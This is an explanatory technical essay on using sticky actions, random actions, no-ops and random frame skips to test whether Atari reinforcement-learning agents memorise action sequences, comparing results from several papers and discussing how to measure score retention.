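Under the criterion Hausknecht and Stone proposed in 2015, the ideal kind of randomness lowers the scores of an agent that memorises without lowering those of an agent that already tolerates randomness. If noise halves every agent's score or leaves every score unchanged, researchers can't tell which agents had memorised their moves. To check a test against this criterion, they need one agent that memorises and one that tolerates randomness.

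### Networks evolved with and without noise

Hausknecht and Stone took their agents from earlier work on neuroevolution, in which a population of neural networks plays a game and the best scorers are bred to produce the next generation. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved networks separately for each of 61 games, over 150 generations of 100 networks. One method, NEAT, changed both the connections in a network and their strengths. A network's fitness was its score in a single episode.

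Some of these networks could only memorise, because they received random numbers unrelated to the game instead of the game screen. The numbers came from a fixed seed and were the same in every episode. These networks still scored about as well as agents trained with Sarsa(λ), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and far better than random play. NEAT did significantly better when its networks received the positions of objects on the screen.

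The 2015 experiment compared two NEAT agents. The first, the memoriser, evolved in fully deterministic games. The second evolved in the same games with epsilon-greedy noise at ε = 0.005, so it scored lower but tolerated randomness better. Hausknecht and Stone call the first agent "known to memorize action sequences" but don't specify what input it received. A network fed random numbers would have been a clearer test case, because it could not have been responding to the screen.

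They tried three kinds of randomness on both agents:

- **Random no-ops.** Each game began with between 0 and 499 do-nothing actions, or up to about eight seconds of waiting. The memoriser's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero either way. But the waiting also did considerable damage to the noise-trained agent, and Hausknecht and Stone thought it might be too harsh.
- **Random actions.** With one draw per frame, an ε of 0.005 means a random action every three seconds or so. This was enough to reduce the memoriser's performance drastically.
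- **Repeated actions.** With probability ε, the agent's last action ran for an extra frame. This hurt the memoriser as much as random actions did and had very little effect on the noise-trained agent.

Repeated actions therefore came closest to meeting the criterion. The result is more convincing because the noise-trained agent coped better with repeats than with random actions, even though it had evolved with random actions. Repeats are generally a milder disturbance, but that alone can't explain the result, because the memoriser suffered just as badly with repeats as with random actions.

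The size of these effects is harder to judge. Hausknecht and Stone published no scores for individual games, only box plots of z-scores. A z-score expresses how far a score x lies from the average:

z = (x − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that game in the same plot. This puts a game with scores in the tens on the same scale as one with scores in the thousands, but it conceals how much of its score an agent lost. Suppose that three levels of noise give scores of 1,000, 990 and 980 in one game, and 1,000, 500 and 0 in another. The z-scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both games, although the harshest noise costs the agent 2 percent of its score in the first and all of it in the second.

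A z-score also depends on which other results are in the plot. Hausknecht and colleagues warned in 2014 that adding copies of a high-scoring or low-scoring agent would shift the other agents' z-scores. Each box in the 2015 plots represents a single evaluation of the 61 games, so luck in any one game doesn't average out. The plots are good evidence that noise hurt one agent more than the other across many games, but a reader can't use them to predict what percentage of its score a memoriser should lose.

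### How the Brute memorises a game

Machado and colleagues used a memoriser whose workings leave no room for doubt. The Brute builds a tree of everything it has tried. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a history, meaning the complete list of actions taken and screens seen up to that point. It learns as follows:

1. Starting from the root, the Brute takes the action with the highest known value at each node and breaks ties at random.
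2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, which may lead to a part of the game it hasn't seen.
3. When the episode ends, it works back from the last node to the root and updates the value of each action it took.
4. In the next episode, it follows whichever path now has the highest value.

The update in step 3 is

Q(h, a) = r + max Q(h′, b),

where r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the history that results, and the maximum is over all the next actions b. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the Brute never prefers them to a path it knows.

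In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn what an action does after a given history. The Brute is also guaranteed to score at least the stored value if it replays the path. Suppose its best path earns 500 points, and a random action at the 40th decision leads to an episode worth 620. In the next episode, the Brute replays the first 39 actions, the random action and every action that followed it.

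Random actions become rarer at nodes that the Brute has visited often, so it searches mainly for small improvements to its best path. This works because single actions matter little in most Atari games. Machado and colleagues give two formulas for the rate of random actions after n visits to a node. They list 0.005/log(n + 2) with their experimental settings, but their description of the algorithm uses 0.05/log(n + 1), which is about ten times as high. Anyone rebuilding the Brute should report which formula they used.

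The method is crude, but in a 2015 evaluation that used a different protocol, it beat the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions make the tree almost useless. The Brute can detect an unexpected outcome because its histories include the screens, so it isn't strictly open-loop. But if a move comes a frame late and the screen looks different, the Brute reaches a node it has never visited, where it has no values and chooses at random. Machado and colleagues' version counts how often each outcome follows an action, but these counts help only if the same history recurs. At p = 0.25, a path with 50 changes of action runs exactly on time about once in 1.8 million attempts. The Brute trained for 50 million frames, which is about 14,000 episodes even if each lasts only one minute.

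### Scores with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with a version of Sarsa(λ) that receives a hand-designed description of the coloured shapes on the screen and their relative positions. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over the last 100 training episodes. The reported results average these scores over 24 training runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and five for DQN, which took more computation to run.

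Each cell below gives the score without sticky actions, the score at p = 0.25, and the second as a percentage of the first.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 (4%) | 4,173 → 3,411 (82%) | 3,501 → 3,123 (89%) |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 (38%) | 2,098 → 1,851 (88%) | 4,687 → 4,552 (97%) |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 (0%) | 32.1 → 31.8 (99%) | 32.2 → 31.6 (98%) |
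| Seaquest | 621 → 81 (13%) | 1,340 → 1,204 (90%) | 1,397 → 1,431 (102%) |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 (10%) | 723 → 583 (81%) | 673 → 687 (102%) |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it came last in all five games. Its Freeway result is weak evidence, because it had barely learned to play that game even without sticky actions.

Machado and colleagues conclude that the Brute was the only algorithm that sticky actions affected substantially. This is fair as a comparison, but Sarsa(λ) also lost 140 points in Space Invaders. That loss is more than seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Sticky actions may have made the game harder, which Machado and colleagues wanted to avoid, or Sarsa(λ) may have been benefiting from determinism. We can't tell which from the scores. DQN's differences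 are smaller, and with only five runs some of them could easily be chance.

### Agents that trained with the noise

Each agent in this comparison was scored under the same condition it trained in. The DQN agents that scored 3,123 in Asterix had trained with sticky actions, and those that scored 3,501 were separate agents that had trained without them. The table therefore shows which learning methods need a deterministic game, but not how a trained policy performs under noise that was absent from its training. DQN could have learned a brittle route in the deterministic game and a more robust way of playing with sticky actions, and still have earned similar scores in both.

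Even in the deterministic condition, DQN and Sarsa(λ) took random actions with ε = 0.01 in the episodes that counted towards their scores. With the frame skip of five that Machado and colleagues used, a full five-minute episode has 3,600 decisions, about 36 of them random. An agent that depended on one exact series of moves would therefore have struggled even without sticky actions. The Brute acted at random much less often. At the rate given in the experimental settings, it would take only two or three random actions in an episode of the same length once it had visited every node on its path 1,000 times.

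Later comparisons with the same design found that learning agents usually do score lower with sticky actions. In 2018, Castro and colleagues ran DQN and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions typically lowered scores, although Rainbow's score in Space Invaders seemed to improve, and Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in both conditions.

A lower score in such a comparison can have causes other than memorised moves. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports a slight fall in mean score over 57 games for an agent that trained and played with sticky actions. Part of this agent learns by predicting which action was taken between one screen and the next. Sticky actions make some of its training labels wrong, because the agent records only the action it requested, which may differ from the one the game carried out. The paper attributes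 the fall to these labels and suggests that a different implementation would make the gap much smaller. It doesn't test this explanation, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the fall came from faulty training data rather than brittle play.

### Random starts and a memoriser with many paths

Researchers have also tried to detect memorisation by changing where an episode begins. Random no-ops do this by making the agent wait. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) proposed human starts, which place the agent at a point taken from a person's game. Van Hasselt and colleagues used 100 such points for each game and counted only the rewards the agent earned afterwards.

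Both methods leave the agent in full control of its actions, and human starts can put it in very different situations. But Machado and colleagues consider them weaker checks than sticky actions because the game remains deterministic after the start. An agent can still exploit a bug that requires perfect timing, as agents have done in Q\*bert, and methods like the Brute still perform well.

No-ops and human starts also have practical drawbacks. The effect of no-ops varies between games, and Machado and colleagues report that they have none in Freeway. With human starts, it is hard to choose positions that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias. Scores from different positions also aren't comparable. For example, an agent can win a full game of Pong with 21 points, but it can't score that many if it takes over late in the match.

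Machado and colleagues report no scores for the Brute under either method, but an example shows when their argument holds. Suppose a test begins with 0 to 30 no-ops, giving 31 possible starting states. A memoriser can store one path for each and use the first few screens to work out which to play. At a frame skip of four, 31 five-minute paths contain about 140,000 actions, which would fit in 140 kilobytes. Finding good paths is harder, because 50 million frames of training provide the equivalent of about 90 full-length episodes per start, compared with about 2,800 for a single start. The paths will probably be worse, but with more training the memoriser can get a high score from every start while using the screen only to choose a path.

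The example assumes that the memoriser has practised from all 31 starts. If the random starts appear only in the evaluation, a memoriser with a single path is likely to fail, as Hausknecht and Stone's did after evolving without no-ops. The same applies to human starts. An agent trained from 100 human starting positions would pass the test by storing 100 paths, but those paths would not help it from positions it had never seen.

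Sticky actions don't depend on this precaution to the same extent, because there are far too many possible disturbances to practise. At a frame skip of four, each change of action can take effect on time, one, two or three frames late, or not at all during that decision. Ten changes therefore have about 9.8 million possible combinations of outcomes. At p = 0.25, a memoriser that stored a perfect response to the 31 likeliest sequences of delays, and always recognised which one was happening, would be prepared for 27 percent of episodes with ten changes of action, but only about one in 200,000 with 50 changes. With random no-ops, 31 stored paths cover every episode. Some delays do no harm, so a real memoriser could do a little better than this, but not enough to succeed on a long route.

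*First return, then explore* (2020) notes that many recent papers still used no-ops, despite these weaknesses and the research community's recommendation to use sticky actions instead.

### Random frame skips

Random frame skips are inconvenient, but they are a reasonably strong test of memorisation. If each action lasts two, three or four frames with equal probability, a stored path of ten actions has a 1 in 59,049 chance of keeping its original timing. Unlike sticky actions, random frame skips can change the timing even when the agent repeats the same action, because they vary how long each decision lasts.

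Machado and colleagues object to the method mainly because it delays the reactions of agents that don't memorise, forces them to use a frame skip and complicates their training. Most learning algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number slightly below one for each decision the agent has to wait. If the length of a decision varies at random, so does the discount for a given amount of playing time.

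They also considered running games in real time, where unpredictable communication delays would naturally disrupt a memorised sequence. But the results would then depend on the computer, and a fast enough connection would make the game deterministic again.

### Agents that memorise levels

Some agents memorise the levels of a game without memorising a series of moves, and action noise may not expose them. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect rewarding objects in grid mazes and avoid harmful ones. In one experiment, they randomly reversed the value of each object with a probability of up to one half, then kept the values fixed for that maze. When the probability was one half, an object's appearance did not predict its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering each maze.

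With small sets of training mazes, the agents came close to the maximum reward even when the objects' values were completely random. They could not have done equally well on new mazes, where they had no way to know which objects to collect. Zhang and colleagues then added sticky actions at p = 0.25 and random starting positions in both training and evaluation. They concluded that this kind of randomness doesn't necessarily prevent or detect memorisation.

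A likely reason is that these agents remember which objects to collect but still find their way by looking at the maze. If a repeated action carries an agent one square too far, it can turn back. Sticky actions disturb its movements but don't change the layout or the value of any object.

Zhang and colleagues could measure the memorisation because they set aside mazes that the agents never saw in training. Atari games don't generate new levels on request. The closest equivalents in the ALE are the alternative game modes and difficulty settings that Machado and colleagues introduced alongside sticky actions.

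## Measuring the score drop of a trained agent

Machado and colleagues scored each agent under the conditions it had trained in, so their results compare learning methods. To measure how much a trained agent depends on noise-free play, a tester has to stop it from learning and score it with and without noise.

### Running the test

1. Choose which saved copy of the agent to test, using a rule set before the test begins.
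2. Freeze the network's weights and keep its way of picking actions the same throughout.
3. Score the agent with the stickiness and ε both at zero.
4. Score it again under sticky actions and, separately, under random actions, at several levels of each.
5. Use a different random seed for each episode, and keep every episode's score as well as the average.
6. Repeat all of this for agents from several independent training runs.

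An agent that keeps learning could adapt to the noise during the test, and two separately trained agents can differ for reasons unrelated to noise. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained six pairs of Breakout agents, with and without sticky actions, and the agent trained with sticky actions had the lower training score in only four pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, average training scores differed by up to 16 points between runs with identical settings. Retesting one frozen agent removes this variation from the comparison, but finding out whether other agents would behave the same way takes more training runs.

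The choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) matters because many papers report the best one. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) evaluated its agent on 100 episodes after every million frames of training, and its headline results use the best evaluation for each game. *Deep Double Q-learning* instead averages the last three evaluations, and notes that picking the best checkpoint should be expected to give higher scores.

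Part of that advantage is luck. If an agent's true average is 400 points throughout training and each evaluation has a standard error of 20, the best of 200 evaluations will be about 455. If a tester divides later scores by 455, noise that had no effect would appear to lower the agent's score by 12 percent.

When a tester picks the checkpoint with the highest score, part of that score may be luck. Scoring the checkpoint again on new episodes removes this error, unless the game is deterministic. In a deterministic game, an agent that always takes its highest-rated action gets the same score every time, so repeating the test doesn't reveal a lucky route. Picking the best checkpoint then favours checkpoints whose route happens to work, and these may lose more under noise than a typical checkpoint would. Testing the final checkpoint avoids this problem.

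Single-episode scores are even more open to selection. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a Python program to play each of six Atari games and revise it after every episode. They report the median, over three runs, of the best score in 20 episodes. Their Pong program went from −8 in one episode to 18 in the next. Of all 360 episodes, 72 percent scored below the best score so far in the same run. The best episode fairly records what the search found, but a robustness test would first need to score the winning program again in new episodes.

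The average score over n episodes has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the episode scores. Under noise, s can easily be as large as the average. The standard error is then 18 percent of the average with 30 episodes and 10 percent with 100.

Running more episodes doesn't help if something else changes between evaluations. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) scored several Pong agents on 30 episodes and later on 100. One agent's average rose from 2.8 to 11.5, and another's from 7.3 to 11.9. Norton attributes this to variation between episodes. But even with the largest possible variation, where every game ends at −21 or 21, the rise from 2.8 to 11.5 would be about two standard errors, so some other difference between the evaluations probably contributed. It is safer to score every condition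 in one batch, with the same code.

### Score retention and its blind spots

Score retention is the score under noise divided by the score without it, for the same trained agent:

R = S_noise / S_clean.

An agent that averages 1,000 points without noise and 400 with it has a retention of 40 percent. When the two averages come from separate sets of episodes, the standard error of R is approximately

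R × √[(SE_noise / S_noise)² + (SE_clean / S_clean)²].

Agents with the same average score drop can fail in very different ways. In this invented example, both agents score 1,000 in every episode without noise, and each plays eight episodes with noise.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores under noise | 30, 40, 40, 40, 50, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 370, 380, 390, 400, 400, 410, 420, 430 |
| Mean | 400 | 400 |
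| Median | 45 | 400 |
| Episodes above 500 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Retention from the mean | 40% | 40% |

Agent A either fails almost at once or plays as well as ever, perhaps because it usually mishandles one difficult moment near the start when the timing changes. Agent B always gets through the early part of the game but loses points later. None of agent A's episodes scored near the mean of 400, and the median doesn't show that it sometimes gets a full score.

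*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, which tested agents on altered games, summarises results with the interquartile mean, the average score after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. This protects against a few outlier episodes, but it is unstable when episodes split into two groups. Agent A's interquartile mean is 283. If one of its three successful episodes had scored 50 points instead, the interquartile mean would be 45, while the ordinary mean would only have fallen to 281. Listing or plotting the individual scores avoids having to choose one summary.

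Retention also assumes that a score of zero means no skill. This fails in Pong, where a player who loses every point scores −21. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, report a Pong agent that scored 21 in the normal game and −4.38 when the opponent stopped moving as the ball came towards the agent. Dividing one by the other gives a meaningless retention of −21 percent. Measuring both scores from the bottom of the scale gives

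(−4.38 + 21) / (21 + 21) = 40 percent.

A tester can subtract the score of a simple reference policy from both scores. Random play is the usual reference, but some games need a better one. In Freeway, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, and holding the stick up earns about 65 percent of the best score without looking at the screen. Norton found two agents that had settled on this strategy, one trained without sticky actions that scored 21.8 and one trained with them that scored 21.9. An agent like this never changes its action, so it would keep close to 100 percent of its score under sticky actions.

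The tester can also record the agent's actions in one episode without noise, replay them under the same noise the live agent faces, and compare the scores. If the live agent scores no higher than the replay, its reactions to the screen aren't helping it recover. A much higher score means those reactions are helping, even if the agent keeps only a small share of its noise-free score.

### Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration

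The best-known test of this kind used an agent that had learned a very long route in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player moves through chambers, collecting keys and diamonds while avoiding traps and enemies. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The probability of doing this by chance is the product of five small probabilities, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

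Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, solved this by training the agent backwards through a recorded game. The recording, made with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Training started near the end of the recording. When at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, they moved the starting point a little earlier. For the first key, the agent started one jump away from it, then halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, and so on back to the normal start of the game.

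Working backwards replaces one very unlikely discovery with many easy ones. Suppose a reward requires N correct choices in a row, with two options each time. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to find it. An agent that works backwards learns one new choice at a time, and each takes roughly N steps, so the total grows with N². For 20 choices, random play needs about a million steps, while working backwards needs a few hundred.

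The agent's reward was the game score, so it was free to depart from the demonstration. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. It also played at a different frame skip and could rarely reproduce the recording's exact states, so it had to cope with situations that were similar to the ones in the demonstration but not identical.

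Salimans and Chen then disturbed the finished agent in three ways:

| Condition | Score | Share of 74,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 74,500 | 100% |
| Sticky actions, p = 0.25 at every frame | 10,000 on average | 13% |
| Random actions, ε = 0.01 | 8,400 on average | 11% |
| 0 to 30 no-ops at the start | at least 71,500 in most episodes | at least 96% in most episodes |

The no-ops lowered the score only slightly, but the other two kinds of noise removed almost nine tenths of it. An evaluation with random starts alone would have made this agent look robust. Even so, 10,000 points was a high score for the time. Salimans and Chen believed that their results under noise still beat everything previously published on the game, but they noted that different papers added different amounts of noise.

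The clean score appears to come from a single 12-minute game, available as a published recording, whereas the two scores under noise are averages. A single good game may overstate the agent's usual performance. But even if the agent's true average without noise were only half the clean score, or 37,250, the two scores under noise would be just 27 and 23 percent of that average.

The agent's play was also slightly random when its clean score was measured, because it sampled each action according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. Salimans and Chen describe the trained policy as having low entropy, meaning that one action usually had most of the probability. The agent could therefore get through 12 minutes despite its own small deviations, although these are a milder test than uniformly random actions.

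It isn't clear how long each random action lasted. Salimans and Chen write that random actions were "repeated for 4 frameskipped steps", which could mean a single decision of four frames, as in DQN, or four decisions, which would be 16 frames if the frame skip was four. In a 12-minute game, the first reading gives about 108 random actions of a fifteenth of a second each. The second gives almost as many, each lasting more than a quarter of a second, long enough to walk off a ledge. The 11 percent retention is easier to compare with other results at ε = 0.01 under the first reading.

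The averages in the invented example also fit both kinds of failure. An average of 10,000 could mean that nearly every game ended at around 10,000 points, which would suggest a common obstacle partway through. It could also mean that one game in eight reached the full 74,500 and the rest ended at about 800, which would suggest an obstacle near the start.

Some of the drop in score probably comes from the noise making the game harder. Salimans and Chen report anecdotally that the same kinds of noise also cut human players' scores significantly, but by less. They give no figures, so we can't subtract the human loss from the agent's. Measured human scores would be valuable because people's losses would come from the added difficulty, not from having memorised a series of button presses.

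These results all come from one agent. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and Salimans and Chen lacked the resources to repeat it and measure how much the outcome varied.

### Breakout agents with random vision layers

Norton's tests from May 2026 show how much agents can differ. An Atari agent's network normally begins with a few vision layers that learn to extract features from the screen. Norton left these layers at random weights and trained only the later ones. Three such agents, each with a different seed and therefore different vision layers, learned Breakout without sticky actions. Norton then scored them with and without sticky actions, and reports 100 episodes per condition for these tests but 50 in the paper's general description of the protocol.

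The table also includes later agents trained with sticky actions, and one agent, b3, whose vision layers were trained in the normal way.

| Agent | Stickiness in training | Score at p = 0 | Score at p = 0.25 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vision layers, seed 5 | 0 | 221 | 130 | 59% |
| Random vision layers, seed 10 | 0 | 350.6 | 25.6 | 7% |
| Random vision layers, seed 0 | 0 | 302.8 | 26.1 | 9% |
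| Random vision layers, three later runs | rising from 0 to 0.25 | not reported | 49, 53 and 63 | – |
| Trained vision layers, b3 | 0.25 | 388 | 298 | 77% |

The three agents trained without sticky actions lost between 41 and 93 percent of their scores when tested with noise. Their ranking also reversed, with seed 10 falling from first to last and seed 5 rising from last to first.

With only three agents, summary figures are of little use. The average of the three retentions is 25 percent, and the average noisy score divided by the average clean score is 21 percent. Neither is close to any agent's retention, since two agents kept less than a tenth of their score and one kept more than half. The uncertainty about each agent is smaller. If Norton's margins are standard errors, seed 5's retention is 59 percent, give or take 8 points.

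The agents whose scores collapsed were still using information from the screen, but what they did with it no longer worked. When Norton switched off the units that were active in the first trained layer, all three agents fell to about two points, with or without sticky actions. Most of the active units were the same in both conditions.

The clean scores varied from episode to episode even though the agents always took their highest-rated action. Random no-ops are a likely cause, because Norton used Stable-Baselines3, whose Atari wrapper adds them by default. If so, these agents, like Salimans and Chen's, could cope with different starting moments but not with disturbances during play.

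The noise may have been harsher than the usual 0.25. Norton lists the sticky-action component for the Stable-Baselines3 agents as VecStickyAction. That library uses "Vec" for layers around a whole group of games running in parallel, which sit outside each game's frame skip. A component there would make one random draw per decision instead of one per frame. Norton doesn't say where the draw happened in this test, so seed 10's 7 percent may not be directly comparable with the 13 percent in Montezuma's Revenge.

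The later runs help to distinguish the effect of not having practiced with sticky actions from the difficulty of playing with them. Agents with random vision layers stalled at about three points when trained at a constant stickiness of 0.25. Norton therefore started the stickiness at zero and raised it as the training score improved, reaching 0.25 as the score approached 200. The three resulting agents, all descended from seed 10, typically scored only 50 to 65 under sticky actions. Seed 10 had scored 25.6 without this practice.

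Practice therefore roughly doubled seed 10's score under noise but left it far below 351. Most of the original drop may reflect how hard Breakout with sticky actions is for this kind of network. Seed 5 complicates this explanation, because it scored 130 without practice. By chance, its random vision layers may suit the task better, or its strategy may be less sensitive to timing. Norton calls it lucky, and one agent is too little evidence to decide.

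Even b3, which had trained with sticky actions throughout, scored 23 percent less with them than without. So an agent can have a retention below 100 percent even when it is familiar with the noise. But b3 isn't a clean comparison for the other agents, because it differs from the first three in both its vision layers and its training noise. The experiment also lacks scores at p = 0 for the three later runs. Those scores would complete a matched two-by-two comparison, with the same type of network trained with and without noise and tested both ways.

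### Sweeping the noise level

Testing at a single noise level can't distinguish an agent that gets steadily worse as noise increases from one that plays well up to a certain level and then fails. Clark and colleagues tested their agents at three values of ε on Phoenix, a shooting game in which the player dodges many projectiles. They also tested versions with one component removed. For these tests, they used the final agent from each training run instead of the best checkpoint, and averaged over three runs.

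| Agent | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 330,000 | 194,000 (59%) | 94,000 (28%) |
| Without max pooling | 406,000 | 171,000 (42%) | 86,000 (21%) |
| Without the larger vision network | 21,000 | 13,000 (62%) | 10,000 (48%) |

Max pooling shrinks the image features by keeping only the largest value in each small region. Removing it raised the score without random actions, but the full version scored higher when one action in a hundred was random. The version without the larger vision network had the best retention, meaning it kept the largest share of its score under random actions, but it also had by far the worst scores. Retention should be reported with the scores because an agent that plays badly has few points to lose.

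The agents in this sweep had already experienced noise in training, because they took random actions for the first 100 million of their 200 million frames. Clark and colleagues also follow Machado and colleagues' evaluation protocol, which includes sticky actions, so the ε = 0 column probably includes some noise too. The sweep measures the effect of adding random actions rather than the full difference between a deterministic game and a noisy one.

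A simple model explains the shape of the full version's decline. Suppose an agent earns points at a steady rate until the game ends. At each decision, it has a small probability h of ending the game through its own mistakes, and the noise adds a further probability kε. The average length of a game is then 1/(h + kε) decisions, compared with 1/h without noise, so

R(ε) = h/(h + kε) = 1/(1 + cε), where c = k/h.

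The score at ε = 0.01 gives c ≈ 70. With that value, the model predicts that the score halves at ε ≈ 0.014 and falls to about 106,000 points at ε = 0.03, fairly close to the measured 94,000. Phoenix gives the player several lives and doesn't award points at a steady rate, so the agreement could be partly luck.

Under this model, strong agents can also have low retention because they play for longer, which gives more chances for a random action to end the game. Suppose two agents are equally likely to die from any given random action, but one normally survives ten times as long as the other. If the longer-lived agent has c = 70, the other has c = 7. At ε = 0.01, the first keeps 59 percent of its score and the second keeps 93 percent. Comparing the agents' deaths per thousand random actions would be fairer.

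Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CDRL*, ran a wider sweep on their own version of Pong. They compared a standard Double DQN network with one modelled on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Training included the usual exploration but no added action noise. They then tested the trained agents with random-action probabilities from 0 to 0.30, together with several levels of image noise, and separately with sticky actions at p = 0.25. The results come from five seeds.

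The standard network won 92 percent of its games without noise, 93 percent when 5 percent of its actions were random, and 84 percent when 20 percent were random. With sticky actions, the standard network won 91.2 percent and the cerebellum-inspired network won 97.6 percent. The experimental design is sound because the same trained agents play at every noise level and the opponent always plays without noise. But the game is not the Atari version, and both networks win so often that a difference is hard to see.

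Noise can also reduce an agent's points score much more than its win rate. A player who wins 70 percent of the points will win more than 99 percent of games played to 21. If noise reduces that to 60 percent of the points, the win rate falls by about a tenth, to about 90 percent, while the average margin falls by more than 40 percent, from about 12 points to about 7.

The image noise in this sweep tests whether the agents relied on what they saw, which action noise can't do. With 5 percent of actions random, the standard network's win rate fell from 93 percent with a clear image to 54 percent at the third of six levels of image noise, although the result varied widely between seeds. An agent that played a stored series of moves would do equally well with a worse image, so these agents must have been relying on what they saw. Similarly, in Phoenix, Clark and colleagues randomly changed the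 brightness, saturation and hue of each frame by up to 10 percent, and their full agent's score dropped from 330,000 to 212,000 points.

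## Training with the noise and comparing results across papers

An agent that loses points when noise is first added at test time may do so because it never trained with noise. If the same kind of agent recovers most of those points after training with the noise, the lack of such training explains most of the drop. If it doesn't, the noisy game may be harder. Papers differ in whether they add noise during training, at test time or not at all, so two scores on the same game can measure different things.

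### Three protocols

| Sticky actions in training | Sticky actions at test | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | How many points can this method earn when the game never varies? |
| No | Yes | How much does this trained policy depend on undisturbed play? |
| Yes | Yes | How well can this method learn to play a game that varies? |

Adding noise only at test time exposes agents that rely on memorised action sequences, but it also penalises agents for conditions absent from their training. Machado and colleagues recommend adding noise during both training and testing, so that every agent has the chance to adapt.

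A paper also has to specify the type of noise, because agents can be trained with random no-ops and then tested with sticky actions they never encountered in training, as the first Go-Explore networks were.

### How Go-Explore turns a route into a policy

In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced a method that uses determinism deliberately. Go-Explore first finds a high-scoring route in a game without noise, then trains a neural network to play well when the game varies. The search repeats four steps:

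1. It picks a saved position from an archive, favouring promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
2. It restores the emulator to exactly that position.
3. It makes 100 random decisions, with a 95 percent chance each time of repeating the previous one, so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. If it reaches a new kind of position, or a known one with more points or by a shorter route, it saves that position and the actions that led there.

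The basic version shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness, and the search treats screens that shrink to the same image as one position. Another version uses domain knowledge, which in Montezuma's Revenge means the character's location, the room, the level and the keys the character holds. Hand-written code reads these from the screen.

The search uses no neural network, and it produces an open-loop list of actions that fails if the game starts with even a few no-ops. In the second phase, a network that sees only the screen learns from these lists by the backward method that Salimans and Chen had used on a human recording. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) found that only 40 percent of attempts succeeded when the network learned from a single route through the first level, while all five attempts succeeded with ten routes each. This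 training took 4.35 billion frames on average, compared with 1.2 billion for one search, but each network needed the routes from ten searches.

### Scores before and after training with sticky actions

The networks in the original announcement were trained and tested with random no-ops but no sticky actions. On 3 December 2018, a week after the announcement, Lehman and colleagues added scores for the same networks tested with sticky actions. On 12 December they added scores for networks that were also trained with sticky actions.

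The 3 December note almost certainly reverses two averages on Montezuma's Revenge, so the table below swaps them. The note gives 19,540 and 72,543 for networks trained "with and without domain knowledge", respectively. If that order were right, sticky actions would have doubled the score of the networks without domain knowledge, from 35,410 to 72,543, and training with sticky actions would then have lowered it to 33,836. Percentages in the table are shares of the score with no-ops only.

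| Game and version | No-ops only | Sticky actions added at test | Retrained with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, with domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 (15%) | 281,264 (60%) |
| Montezuma's Revenge, without | 35,410 | 19,540 (55%) | 33,836 (96%) |
| Pitfall, with domain knowledge | just over 21,000 | 4,655 (22%) | 20,527 (98%) |

In the second and third rows, retraining recovered at least 90 percent of the lost points. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the network had not trained with sticky actions, which made these games only slightly harder for a network that had. Without the retraining scores, a tester might have concluded that this kind of network could not learn to play Pitfall well with sticky actions.

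In the first row, retraining recovered just over half of the lost points. Some of the remaining gap may be because sticky actions make the game harder. These networks played much longer games, solving 29 levels on average without sticky actions, which gave them more chances to make a fatal mistake. But Lehman and colleagues thought more training would raise the scores a little. They had also raised the usual limit on game length to see how far the first networks could get, and they don't state whether the later tests used the same limit.

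Later versions scored much higher with sticky actions at test:

| Version | Sticky actions while finding routes | Montezuma's Revenge, without domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with | Pitfall, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, retrained | No | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | No | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| *First return, then explore*, restoring positions | No | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
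| *First return, then explore*, playing back to positions | Yes | – | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The tests in the last three rows combined sticky actions with random no-ops. In Ecoffet and colleagues' tests, the networks without domain knowledge completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 99.8 percent of the time, so they had learned more than one fixed series of moves.

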